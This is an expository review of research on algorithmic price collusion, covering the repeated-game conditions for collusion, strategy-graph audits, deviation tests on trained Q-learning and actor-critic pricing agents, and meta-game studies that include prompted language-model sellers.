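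How patient the sellers must be depends on the price. Write π_C for the profit from keeping to the high price, π_D for the profit from the best undercut and π_N for the profit at the one-round equilibrium. Grim trigger deters undercutting when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

For the monopoly price, the threshold is the 0.39 found earlier. Restricting sellers to three prices hardly changes it, because 1.699 is close to the best undercut. For the midpoint price, the gain from undercutting is 0.60, so the threshold is 0.60 / 8.69, or about 0.07. Sellers who care very little about the future can therefore sustain a price 15 per cent above the competitive one, at least when the only way to undercut is to drop to 1.473.

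Punishment does not have to be permanent. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives the condition for a punishment that lasts T rounds, after which the high price returns. If the punished seller earns π_N in each of those rounds, the condition is

π_D − π_C ≤ (π_C − π_N) · (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

At the monopoly price, a firm gains 7.42 by undercutting, and each round of punishment costs it 11.45 before discounting. One round is enough to deter undercutting if the discount factor δ is at least 0.65, and two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.45. At 0.95, the usual value in these experiments, a single round at the competitive price costs the undercutter 10.88 in present value, well over the 7.42 it gains.

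Short memories do not rule out these strategies either. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved that the subgame perfect folk theorem still holds when players remember only one round, if they are patient and have a rich enough set of actions. The theorem does not cover this game, which has only three prices, but collusion is evidently still possible in it.

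The folk theorem establishes which outcomes are possible but not which will occur, so the share of known equilibria that are collusive, 73 of 101, is not the probability of collusion. That probability depends on how the agents learn. Meylahn (2024) studied this for the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two actions per player, by working out which starting strategies lead a particular learning algorithm to each equilibrium.

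Wang and Wu obtain a much stronger result for a different learning rule. Each of their sellers holds a belief about its rivals' strategies, plays close to its best reply, and replaces the belief if their behaviour contradicts it. A seller also occasionally abandons a belief that fits the evidence, but less often when its profits are high. The seller with the lowest profit is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so arrangements tend to last when the worst-off seller does well. They apply the rule to repeated competition in which sellers choose quantities instead of prices. With sufficiently patient sellers, long enough memories, accurate monitoring and suitable settings, every long-run outcome is an approximate equilibrium in which all sellers earn more than in the one-round equilibrium. For identical sellers, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.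 Real pricing agents do not follow this rule exactly, but any that resembled it would pass an equilibrium test because they had learned to collude.

### Reading the price together with the regret

Two grim trigger sellers at the monopoly price have a regret of 7.42 in the one-round game and none in the repeated game at δ = 0.95, as the earlier example showed. But at δ = 0.3, keeping to the monopoly price is worth 48.2 and undercutting is worth 50.7, so the repeated-game regret is 2.5. The strategies and prices are the same in all three cases. Many learning programs have a discount factor set in their code, but a tester would have to choose one for a language model, and that choice can reverse the test's result.

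Once the tester has fixed the discount factor, the price level and the repeated-game regret together give four possible results.

| | No profitable deviation found | A profitable deviation exists |
|---|---|---|
| Price near 1.473 | Competition from the starting states tested | A seller is missing a chance to earn more, possibly by leading prices up |
| Price well above 1.473 | High prices that sustain themselves | High prices that persist because an agent failed to find a better reply |

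The top right cell shows why a failed test is not always bad for customers. Suppose both sellers charge 1.473 and the rival always copies the price it saw in the previous round. A seller that raises its price to 1.925 loses 10.50 in the first round and gains 11.45 in every later one, for a net discounted gain of about 207 at δ = 0.95. The competitive pair therefore fails the repeated-game test by a wide margin. An authority that required agents to pass that test but ignored the price would encourage them to collude.

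High prices from which a firm could profitably deviate are harder to recognise because they can look like collusion. In the model of *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), firms that cannot carry out complex strategies sometimes drive prices up together to near the monopoly level, then begin to undercut each other until prices fall. The price record resembles a cartel followed by a price war, but the learning process alone produces it, and the high prices are not an equilibrium. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices and attributes the temporary survival of high prices to random drift in what the agents learn. An agent without memory cannot respond to a price cut, so if a tester froze both agents and undercut one of them, the price cut would be profitable.

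*Artificial Collusion* takes this reading furthest, arguing that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm, and that the first alternative pricing rule considered outperforms it. To collude this way, competitors would have to commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and starting time, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. These arguments give good reason to doubt that independent firms would collude through plain Q-learning, but they are less reassuring about pricing agents in general because they rest on the weaknesses of one algorithm.

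An agent's response to a price change can also be misread, because punishing a rival's price rise is compatible with equilibrium. Banerjee cites a 2024 result by Epivent and Lambin, who found that the Q-learning agents of the standard experiments cut their prices after a rival's price rise as well as after a cut. This seems odd behavior for colluding sellers, and Banerjee instead built neural-network sellers that follow rises and punish cuts. But in one of Eschenbaum and Meylahn's partly collusive equilibria, a seller that raises its price from 1.699 to 1.925 triggers a round at 1.473, just as a seller that undercuts does. This response doesn't reduce either seller's profit as long as both stay at 1.699, so the equilibrium conditions don't rule it out.

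### Mapping what an agent would do next

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose an audit that needs neither profits nor a discount factor. The authority obtains a frozen copy of each agent, which no longer learns, and records the price it would choose in every state. This requires more access than examining past prices or estimating regret from a seller's own records, but less than examining source code and training data. The recorded prices determine which state follows each one, and drawing an arrow from each state to the next produces what Eschenbaum and Meylahn call a strategy graph.

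Their idea is that punishment leaves a visible shape in this graph. If a deviation must lead to low prices before the high price returns, many states will reach the attractor only through a punishment state. Two measurements capture this, both taken on the largest connected part of the graph:

- **Maximum betweenness.** For each state outside the attractor, count the states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The maximum betweenness is the largest of these counts.
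- **Attractor in-degree.** Count the states that lead directly to the attractor, including the attractor itself if it is a single state. If the attractor is a cycle, take the average over its states.

Three strategies on the nine-state graph illustrate the measurements. In the first, both sellers always charge 1.473. In the second, both charge 1.925 if the last round's prices were both 1.925 or both 1.473, and 1.473 otherwise, so any deviation leads to one round of punishment. The third is grim trigger at 1.925.

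| | Always 1.473 | One round of punishment | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the largest part | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

With one round of punishment, seven states lead to the punishment state, where both sellers charge 1.473. That state then leads to the attractor, where both charge 1.925. The punishment state lies on eight paths, counting its own, and only two transitions enter the attractor. When both sellers always charge 1.473, every state leads directly to that pair of prices, so there is no bottleneck.

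Across the 101 equilibria, maximum betweenness is 1 in every competitive case and at least 5 in every fully collusive one. The average attractor in-degree falls from 6.75 in the competitive class to 2.48 in the fully collusive class. Betweenness correlates with the Collusion Index at +0.94, and in-degree at −0.83. Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose these measurements by studying the same equilibria, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A better test was whether the measurements would also work on agents that had learned their strategies.

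### Results for trained agents

For that test, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of agents with the Q-learning algorithm of Calvano and colleagues. Each pair played a million rounds with fifteen prices, which gives 225 states. None of the 500 pairs trained at the usual discount factor of 0.95 ended at competitive profits, and their lowest Collusion Index was 0.13. To get competitive examples, they also trained pairs at five lower discount factors, down to 0.1. The average index rose from 0.20 at the lowest discount factor to 0.65 at the highest.

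They then repeated the analysis with five prices and 600 runs of Decentralized Q-learning, an algorithm proven to converge to equilibrium in certain games. As a further check, they pooled the 500 pairs trained at 0.95 with 500 pairs that matched agents from different training runs. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) that such agents generally fail to collude with a rival they did not train against.

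| Correlation with the Collusion Index | 101 equilibria | 1,800 trained pairs | Decentralized Q-learning | Original and rematched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.94 | +0.67 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average steps to the attractor | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.55 | +0.18 |

All the correlations have the predicted sign. Across the 1,800 pairs, their magnitudes range from 0.57 to 0.67, which is substantial but leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. Part of the pooled correlation could reflect the discount factor, which influences both the graph and the profits, but the relationship also appears among agents that share a discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation is +0.73 for betweenness and −0.56 for in-degree. Among the pairs at that discount factor with an index above 0.8, the median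 maximum betweenness is 223 out of a possible 224, so in a typical pair almost every state returns to the high price through the same bottleneck.

With 21 prices and twice as much training, almost every pair colluded, and the correlations at 0.95 weakened to +0.60 and −0.35 because there was less variation to explain. The rematched pairs are more worrying for an auditor, because they show that a bottleneck from training can evidently remain after the collusion has gone. Their prices were mostly close to competitive, yet their average maximum betweenness was still 89 out of 224, and within this group it had almost no correlation with the index (+0.06).

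Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore describe the audit as a screen to help an authority decide where to look, and they offer no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive. A bottleneck might come from an operational constraint, or from arbitrary choices in states that the agent rarely visited while learning. The graph doesn't include prices, so it cannot show that prices in the attractor are high. Someone would also have to check that the frozen agent is the one the firm uses.

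The number of questions is modest in the standard experiment but grows quickly with more memory or more sellers. Remembering two rounds instead of one raises the number of states from 225 to 50,625, and four sellers with two rounds of memory have about 2.6 billion. Sampling the states would require fewer questions but might miss the states that reveal the punishment. The method also assumes that an agent gives one definite answer in each state, which is not true of agents that randomise or continue to learn.

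### The blind spot for permanent punishment

In the nine-state example, grim trigger has a maximum betweenness of 1 and an attractor in-degree of 8, almost the same values as permanent competition. The audit covers only the largest part of the graph, and the high price is in a separate part, with no path back to it after a deviation. This is why 27 equilibria with a self-sustaining high price are classified as competitive.

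Looking at the highest-priced attractor instead does not fix the audit. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried this on the 101 equilibria, the correlation for betweenness fell from +0.94 to +0.02, because the high-priced part of a grim trigger graph contains no punishment path to detect. This change would also require the auditor to know the prices. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026) describes a rival audit that uses prices. It scores every attractor by how far its average price lies above the one-round equilibrium, weighted by the share of states that lead to it. That audit would count the high price in the example, but with a weight of only one ninth. With fifteen prices, a single isolated state would have a weight of 1/225, although two sellers who started there would never leave.

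How much this matters depends on whether agents learn such strategies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that they seldom do. In 97.7 per cent of the 1,800 runs, the attractor that the agents reached after training was the one in the largest part of the graph. Calvano and colleagues likewise found punishments of limited length, followed by a gradual return to high prices. This makes sense for agents that try random prices while learning, since under grim trigger a single experiment would permanently end the high profits. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), however, includes grim trigger among three classes of strategy that can produce lasting high prices under Q-learning. And if a firm knew that the authority relied on this audit, it could write grim trigger into its pricing rule by hand and pass.

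## Reinforcement-learning duopolies tested for profitable deviations

An audit of the strategy graph does not include profits, so it cannot show whether an agent would gain by undercutting. Several experiments measure that gain using trained agents that no longer learn. The reported gains range from a few thousandths of a per cent to more than 17 per cent of profit. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many alternative strategies the experimenters considered.

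### Q-learning and the forced price cut

The later experiments build on the one that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 states and a column for each of the 15 prices. The cell Q(s, p) holds the agent's estimate of what charging p in state s is worth, including later profits. After each round, the agent updates only the cell it has just used:

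new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max over p′ of Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit from that round, s′ is the next state, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, controls how far one round moves the estimate. In round t the agent picks a random price with probability exp(−0.000004 · t), and otherwise the price with the highest value in its row. That probability is 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million. Over all of training, the agent visits each of the 3,375 cells about 20 times through random choice alone. Training ends when neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

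Across 1,000 pairs trained this way, the Collusion Index averaged 0.85. To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to charge, for a single round, the price that would maximize its profit in that round. The rival then lowered its own price, and both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the agent's discounted profit, on average by 3 to 4 per cent. Cuts to the other lower prices on the grid almost always reduced it too.

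Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the agents were playing best replies. In about half of the pairs, both agents were doing as well as they could against each other in the states they actually visited. The average shortfall was 0.2 per cent of profit in those states and 1.8 per cent across all 225 states. Both agents played best replies in 67 per cent of pairs that settled on constant prices, 29 per cent of pairs that alternated between two states and under 3 per cent of pairs with longer cycles. In many cases the agents missed a best reply only because the ideal price lay between two prices on the grid. Calvano and colleagues concluded that there was little scope for exploiting a trained agent, "no matter how smart the opponent is", but later work disputes this.

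### Faster learners with continuous prices

Q-learning is slow because each round changes only one cell of its table. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests whether newer algorithms collude sooner by putting soft actor-critic agents into the same market. Each agent has a critic network, which estimates the value of a price in a given state, and an actor network, which learns to choose prices with high estimates. Adjusting a network after one price also changes its estimates for similar prices, so the agent needs no grid and can charge any price between about 1.43 and 1.97. It explores by drawing its price from a bell curve whose width depends on the state. It maximises average profit per round, without a discount factor.

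Frick ran 100 training sessions of 50,000 rounds each, compared with roughly a million rounds for Q-learning. The Collusion Index ended between 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of about 0.3. Two sellers picking prices at random would score about 0.4, so the profits alone are weak evidence that the agents had learned anything.

For the deviation test, Frick stopped both agents from learning, removed the randomness from their prices and let them play for 50 rounds to settle. One agent then charged the price that would maximize its profit for one round, given the rival's last price, and both then followed their learned strategies. Frick compared the deviator's profit over 100 rounds with its profit in a run without the deviation. Testing both agents in every session gave 200 cases at each stage of training.

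| Rounds of training | Unprofitable cuts (per cent of cases) | Median gain (per cent of profit) | Upper quartile of gains (per cent of profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 | 0.0012 | 0.0083 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 0.0042 | 0.035 |
| 30,000 | 29 | 0.0071 | 0.044 |
| 40,000 | 31 | 0.0059 | 0.033 |
| 50,000 | 36 | 0.0029 | 0.017 |

At the end of training, the price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 43. The interval treats the 200 cases as independent, although each session supplies two, so the uncertainty may be larger. When the cut was profitable, it typically gained hundredths of a per cent, and at most about 1 per cent with later profits discounted at 0.95.

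The share of unprofitable cuts is highest at the earliest stage in the table, when prices were still close to competitive. An agent's best one-round price is then almost the same as its current price, so the forced cut barely changes its profit. Whether that change is a gain or a loss is weak evidence about punishment. A tester who looked only at this share would conclude that the agents became less collusive as their prices rose.

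In the 36 per cent of cases that passed at the end, the rival punished a price cut for one round and prices then rose gradually. Frick mapped one session and found two points where prices settled. Prices returned to the high level after small cuts, but large cuts left both sellers near the competitive price. When Frick repeated the cuts for five rounds, 83 per cent of those that had been unprofitable for one round stayed unprofitable. Other prices did no better on average than the best one-round price. With three sellers, the share of cases that passed fell to 30 per cent.

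A different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, raised the index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds, a tenth of the time. Its agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so the rival could have undercut them without retaliation.

### What a tolerance of 1 per cent lets through

If a tester sets ε at 1 per cent of profit, almost all of Frick's sessions pass as approximate equilibria. The result is weaker than it sounds because the test spreads the gain from a single round over a hundred rounds.

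Two sellers who both charge 1.56 earn 25.78 each and have a Collusion Index of 0.30, about the average in Frick's sessions. If one seller cuts its price to 1.51 for one round and the rival never reacts, the seller that cut its price earns 26.03. That is 0.9 per cent more in that round but only about 0.01 per cent more over 100 rounds. Frick's median gain is below this 100-round figure and the upper quartile is above it. Gains of this size are therefore about what a tester would measure if rivals never punished a price cut.

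At the monopoly price, an unpunished cut earns 22 per cent more in its round, or 0.22 per cent more over 100 rounds. Two agents that charged 1.925 unconditionally would therefore pass a test of one-round cuts with ε at 1 per cent of average profit, although either could earn 22 per cent more by undercutting in every round. A sensible ε is well below what the deviation would gain if the rival did not respond. For a single-round cut from 1.56, that means a few thousandths of a per cent, but for a permanent cut from the monopoly price, 1 per cent is strict enough.

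Gains of a hundredth of a per cent are very hard to measure by sampling. In the earlier example with ten strategies per seller, measuring regret to within 0.01 per cent of the profit range requires estimating each average to within 0.005 per cent. For this precision, Hoeffding's formula gives about 1.8 billion runs per profile. If the tester knows that the standard deviation of a run is 1 per cent of the range, Bennett's inequality reduces this to about 830,000.

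Frick needed only one run with the price cut and one without it to measure the gain exactly, because frozen agents that do not randomise earn the same profits every time in a market with fixed demand. The remaining uncertainty comes from training, since a new pair of agents may learn different strategies. More training sessions give a more precise estimate of the share of pairs that pass, but halving the width of the interval around that estimate takes about four times as many sessions.

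### Price cuts when demand changes

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied two Q-learning agents that sell identical products, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each round, demand is high or low with equal probability, and both agents observe it before choosing one of 11 prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 0, and the monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. Undercutting is more tempting in a high-demand round because the immediate gain is larger, while the punishment comes in later rounds, when demand is lower on average.

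At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome was that both agents charged the same price regardless of demand. This happened in 49 per cent of sessions, with an average price of 2.66 and 81 per cent of the monopoly profit. The effect of a forced price cut depends on later demand, so Ye simulated each cut 1,000 times. The smallest cut, 0.5, was profitable 17 per cent of the time when demand was low and 31 per cent when it was high. On average, it earned the deviating agent 81 and 91 per cent, respectively, of what keeping its price would have earned. Larger cuts also earned less on average than keeping the price.

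The 17 and 31 per cent also count cases where a deviation paid off only because of a lucky run of demand, so they are not the shares of pairs that fail the test. In one session that Ye describes, a price cut made when demand was high paid off on two of the possible demand paths, which had a combined probability of 18.75 per cent. An equilibrium test needs the average payoff over all paths. With frozen strategies and known probabilities, the tester could calculate that average exactly by solving 242 linear equations, one for each state, instead of simulating.

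At a discount factor of 0.76, agents in 49 per cent of sessions instead charged less when demand was high, with average prices of 1.05 in high demand and 2.11 in low. About 55 per cent of deviations were profitable. Ye attributes this to the agents' short memory. In almost all these sessions, both agents sometimes charge 0.5 in high demand during ordinary play, and they would also charge 0.5 to punish a deviation. An agent that remembers only the last prices cannot tell punishment from ordinary play, so the punishment soon ends. Ye suggests that the pattern persists because play quickly returns to it after random experiments, so most of the learning happens in its states.

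### One price cut, every price cut, or the best reply

Most of these tests change an agent's price for one round. If a price cut is profitable, the gain is a lower bound on the agent's regret, but an unprofitable cut doesn't show that every other deviation would be unprofitable too.

Trying all 14 other prices in every state the pair visits can rule out a profitable one-round change followed by a return to the agent's learned strategy. But that strategy may respond poorly to what happens after the change. The three-price market from the previous section shows how much this test can miss. Suppose seller 1 always charges 1.925. Seller 2 also charges 1.925, but if seller 1 undercuts that price, seller 2 charges 1.699 for one round and then returns to 1.925 whatever seller 1 does.

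A tester forces seller 1 to cut its price from 1.925 to 1.699 for one period. Seller 1 earns 41.00 in that period, 21.97 in the next, when it returns to 1.925 while its rival charges 1.699, and 33.75 per period after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the cut loses 3.94 compared with staying at 1.925. A cut to 1.473 loses more, so the pair passes the test. But seller 1 could gain by charging 1.473 during the punishment, which earns 30.99, and cutting to 1.699 again as soon as the rival returns to 1.925. Alternating between profits of 41.00 and 30.99 has a total discounted value of 722, against 675 for staying at 1.925, so the true regret is 7 per cent of profit.

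Dynamic programming finds such plans. The tester freezes the rival, so that it charges a known price r(s) in each state s. The most that a seller can earn from state s onwards, V(s), then satisfies

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ · V(p, r(s))],

where the new pair of prices, (p, r(s)), is the next state. A computer starts with any guess for the 225 values and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass cuts the largest possible error by at least 5 per cent, so 180 passes reduce it ten-thousandfold, which takes a moment. Subtracting what the agent actually earns from V gives its regret against all 15²²⁵ possible strategies. A longer memory would not help the deviator, because the rival reacts only to the last round's prices.

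A tester can establish the same thing by checking single-round changes in all 225 states and finding no gain in any of them. This is the one-shot deviation principle. It does not apply if the tester checks only the states the pair normally visits.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran both kinds of test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard market. The one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. In the units used here, it gained 3.5 at once and lost 20.8 afterwards. But the best reply raised an agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both agents were already playing a best reply in only one pair. At the average price of 1.775, undercutting in every round without punishment would raise profit by only about 10 per cent, so the best replies probably also steer the rival into states where it charges more than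 usual.

This is hard to reconcile with the shortfall of 0.2 per cent that Calvano and colleagues reported. Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds and restarted play from a random state every 10,000. When they retrained five pairs, a small sample, under a version of the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent.

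They attribute most of the remaining gap to which deviations were considered. They read the 0.2 per cent as the gain from changing one price and then following the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading because the equation for V is not linear, but they also call the resulting strategies best responses. Computing V for their original 1,000 pairs would settle the question.

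### Collusion or failed learning

Both sides of this dispute accept that the prices are high. They disagree about whether punishment keeps them high.

Calvano and colleagues argue that it does, citing evidence beyond the forced cuts. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the Collusion Index fell to 0.16. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, made only modest extra profits. Across learning settings, harsher punishment correlated with higher profits (0.76). After a small forced cut, both agents went below the deviator's price before recovering, which a mere drift back to the resting point would not obviously explain. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply to critics, that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

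Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 89 per cent of pairs, all 225 states lead to the same long-run prices. They argue that prices would therefore return to their high level after any shock, so the recovery is not evidence of a rule against undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had reported 92 per cent and took it as a sign that the agents reliably restart cooperation. Even agents with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, although they took 14 rounds on average instead of five.

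Agents also start price wars after a price rise, which supports the same conclusion. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, add that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium and punish departures from those outcomes too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched their agents with a grim trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it and permanently lost the high price.

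Punishing a price rise is weak evidence against collusion because it is compatible with equilibrium, as the partly collusive example in the previous section showed. The grim trigger test is also weak evidence because it pits a frozen agent against an opponent it never trained against, and an equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to its actual rival. The best-reply calculation avoids both problems. If an agent could change its strategy and earn 10 per cent more against the rival it trained with, the pair is not in equilibrium, and their prices are not collusive in the strict sense that Calvano and colleagues themselves use.

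The punishments may still have mattered during training. Late in training, when agents rarely choose prices at random, an experiment is usually a single random price followed by a return to the learned strategy. The punishments make this kind of deviation unprofitable, so they could have kept the agents' own experiments from undermining the high prices, while doing little to deter a competitor that had calculated its best reply.

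Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, regards punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude only if it costs the punisher money in the short term. A seller whose rival undercuts it will often lower its own price simply because that is the most profitable short-run response, as in any competitive market. By Dorner's standard, the average response in the 2020 experiment was mild. At a long-run price of 1.78, the most profitable one-round cut is to about 1.60, and a rival expecting that lower price to continue would do best at about 1.53. The rival actually charged about 1.54. Dorner allows that mild responses can sometimes sustain collusion, and suggests also looking for sellers that pass up obvious short-term gains. However, an agent that has failed to learn will also pass up these gains.

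High prices can arise without punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their data and then charge the best price for that estimate, without ever punishing competitors. A seller that leaves its competitors out of the estimate can underestimate how much buyers care about price, and so charge too much. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the term "spurious" collusion for the high prices that algorithms without memory reach. Lambin extends this diagnosis to the Q-learning experiments, arguing that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishments are also spurious.

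In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) describes a case that fits neither label well, in which agents learned strategies that did not depend on the rival's prices. An agent that cut its price then punished itself, which kept the high prices stable. This is not collusion as defined here, because the rival does not respond to the cut, but an authority could not clear such software just because it ignores competitors' prices.

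Buyers pay the same high price under either explanation, but improving one firm's software would have different effects. If effective punishment sustains the price, a better algorithm will find undercutting unprofitable and leave the price where it is. If the price is high because the agents have failed to learn, a better algorithm will undercut it, and the price should fall unless the rival's software also changes.

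## Choosing a pricing algorithm as a game: two meta-game studies

A seller that finds a better algorithm will switch to it, and its rival may then switch too. Whether high prices survive depends on which algorithms the sellers would choose if each cared only about its own profit. Economists model this choice as a meta-game, in which each seller's move is a pricing algorithm and its settings, and the payoff is the profit the algorithm earns. In equilibrium, neither seller would gain by replacing its algorithm. According to Frick, den Boer and colleagues used this framework in 2022 to argue that Q-learning may not be a stable choice, because a rational firm would exploit a rival's algorithm while it was still training.

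Two simulation studies have since computed such equilibria and reached different conclusions. Luo and colleagues found that sellers acting independently can settle on software that keeps profits well above the competitive level. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, found that such sellers would choose settings that lead to almost competitive prices. They concluded that designers would have to coordinate to arrive at strongly collusive settings.

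### Agents trained before they meet

A firm is unlikely to let an untrained program charge random prices for a million rounds. Luo and colleagues therefore give most of their agents a pretrained policy, a pricing rule learned in advance. They produced 1,000 policies in 500 training sessions modelled on those of Calvano and colleagues, then matched policies from different sessions.

The researchers sorted the policies by how much each earns against its training partner and against a rival that plays the exact best reply to it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these two payoffs can differ widely. A player that always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner, but against a best reply it earns 11.6 while its rival earns 59.7. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's previous move, earns 60.2 against a best reply, because the best reply is to cooperate.

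Luo and colleagues used three categories:

- **Less colluding.** Profits are in the bottom third against the training partner and the middle third against a best reply.
- **Colluding.** Profits are in the top third against the partner but the bottom third against a best reply.
- **Robustly colluding.** Profits are in the top third against both.

The robustly colluding policies come closest to collusion in the strict sense, because they keep earning well even against a rival that pursues only its own profit. However, Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among the pretrained pairs, meaning punishments that serve the punishing agent's own interest.

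Once deployed, an agent keeps learning by the standard Q-learning rule, at a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. A meta-strategy combines a category of policy with a learning rate, which gives nine options. The tenth is a randomly filled Q-table with a learning rate of 0.5. In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues also rescaled the agents' profit estimates so that the highest matched the monopoly profit. With estimates this high, the price an agent has just charged usually earns less than expected, so the agent switches to another. It therefore experiments without choosing prices at random.

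To build one meta-game, they drew a policy at random for each meta-strategy and simulated every pairing from 100 random starting states. They did this 40 times, with new policies each time, for 4,000 runs per pairing. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes, as Amazon's pricing tool allows. The ten meta-strategies make 55 distinct pairings, so the experiment simulated about 2.2 billion rounds.

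### What sellers choose among Q-learning programs

When both sellers have a cost of 1, the meta-game has a pure equilibrium in which both choose a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5. Their Collusion Index is about 0.7 by the end of the run. There is also a mixed equilibrium, with an index of about 0.5, in which a seller picks that option 49 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a robustly colluding policy, usually with a lower learning rate.

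A colluding policy is easy to exploit, so it needs a high learning rate to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar rival. A robustly colluding policy is already hard to exploit, and a high learning rate would overwrite the behaviour that protects it. Untrained agents reached an index of about 0.65 against each other, but no seller would choose one in equilibrium because most pretrained agents exploit them.

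Luo and colleagues base the equilibria on lower profits, which give an index of about 0.5 in the pure equilibrium and 0.35 in the mixed one. These profits are probably lower because they include the early rounds, when the agents are still adjusting to each other. The same calculation for the other Q-learning games gives the figures below, which are accurate only to about 0.05 because the published profits are rounded.

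| Game | Choices in the mixed equilibrium | Collusion Index |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | Colluding 49%, robustly colluding 51% | 0.35 |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | Robustly colluding 83%, less colluding 17% | 0.20 |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | Robustly colluding 53%, colluding 25%, less colluding 23% | 0.20 |
| Both costs 1, less optimistic estimates also allowed | Robustly colluding 100% | 0.25 |
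| Costs 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | High-cost seller: robustly colluding 76%, colluding 24%. Low-cost seller: less colluding 100% | 0.25 |

With only 3,000 rounds, sellers have less time to recover from being exploited, so they prefer policies that are robust from the start. Lower costs make undercutting more profitable, which also makes sellers more cautious.

Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down when costs differ, because the low-cost seller has more to gain from undercutting and picks a less collusive policy that hardly adapts. "Breaks down" is a little strong, since both sellers still earn more than they would under competition. The high-cost seller's equilibrium profit is about 19, compared with 17 under competition, and the low-cost seller's is about 36, compared with 31 (all multiplied by 100 to match the units used here). Most of the excess goes to the low-cost seller.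 Calvano and colleagues reported an index of 0.76 when one seller's cost was twice the other's, but they gave both sellers identical software settings.

### Bandit algorithms and language models

Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB is a standard method for bandit problems, in which a program has to find out which of several options pays best. In each state, their version picks the price p with the highest value of

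average profit from p + √(2 · ln n / nₚ),

where n counts the visits to that state and nₚ counts the visits on which the agent charged p. The term under the root favours prices that the agent has seldom tried.

UCB agents colluded more than Q-learning agents. In equilibrium, sellers chose colluding or robustly colluding policies and earned about 30 each, an index of roughly 0.67. But these policies were easier to exploit than their Q-learning counterparts. Luo and colleagues then added a single Q-learning option, the randomly filled table that had done badly against other Q-learning agents, and sellers chose it with 48 per cent probability in the mixed equilibrium. An equilibrium among UCB agents is therefore a poor predictor of what a seller would choose if other algorithms were available.

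For language models, the prompt takes the place of training. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini either a record of earlier play or no record, and sometimes added a sentence of strategic advice. They tested six combinations over 50 rounds with four permitted prices. Two of the six were equilibrium choices. One combined a record of play against tit-for-tat with advice to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other used a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learning agent, without advice. Agents with these prompts earned between 29 and 31, an index of about 0.6 to 0.75, whether they faced themselves or each other.

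Without a record of earlier play, the same model charged the competitive price unless the run started at high prices. It did slightly better than the agent trained on tit-for-tat when the two competed. This pairing is not an equilibrium, because a seller facing the tit-for-tat agent would earn more by cooperating. The same model can therefore price competitively or collusively depending on the prompt a firm gives it, so a tester would need both the model and the prompt.

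### Settings chosen from scratch

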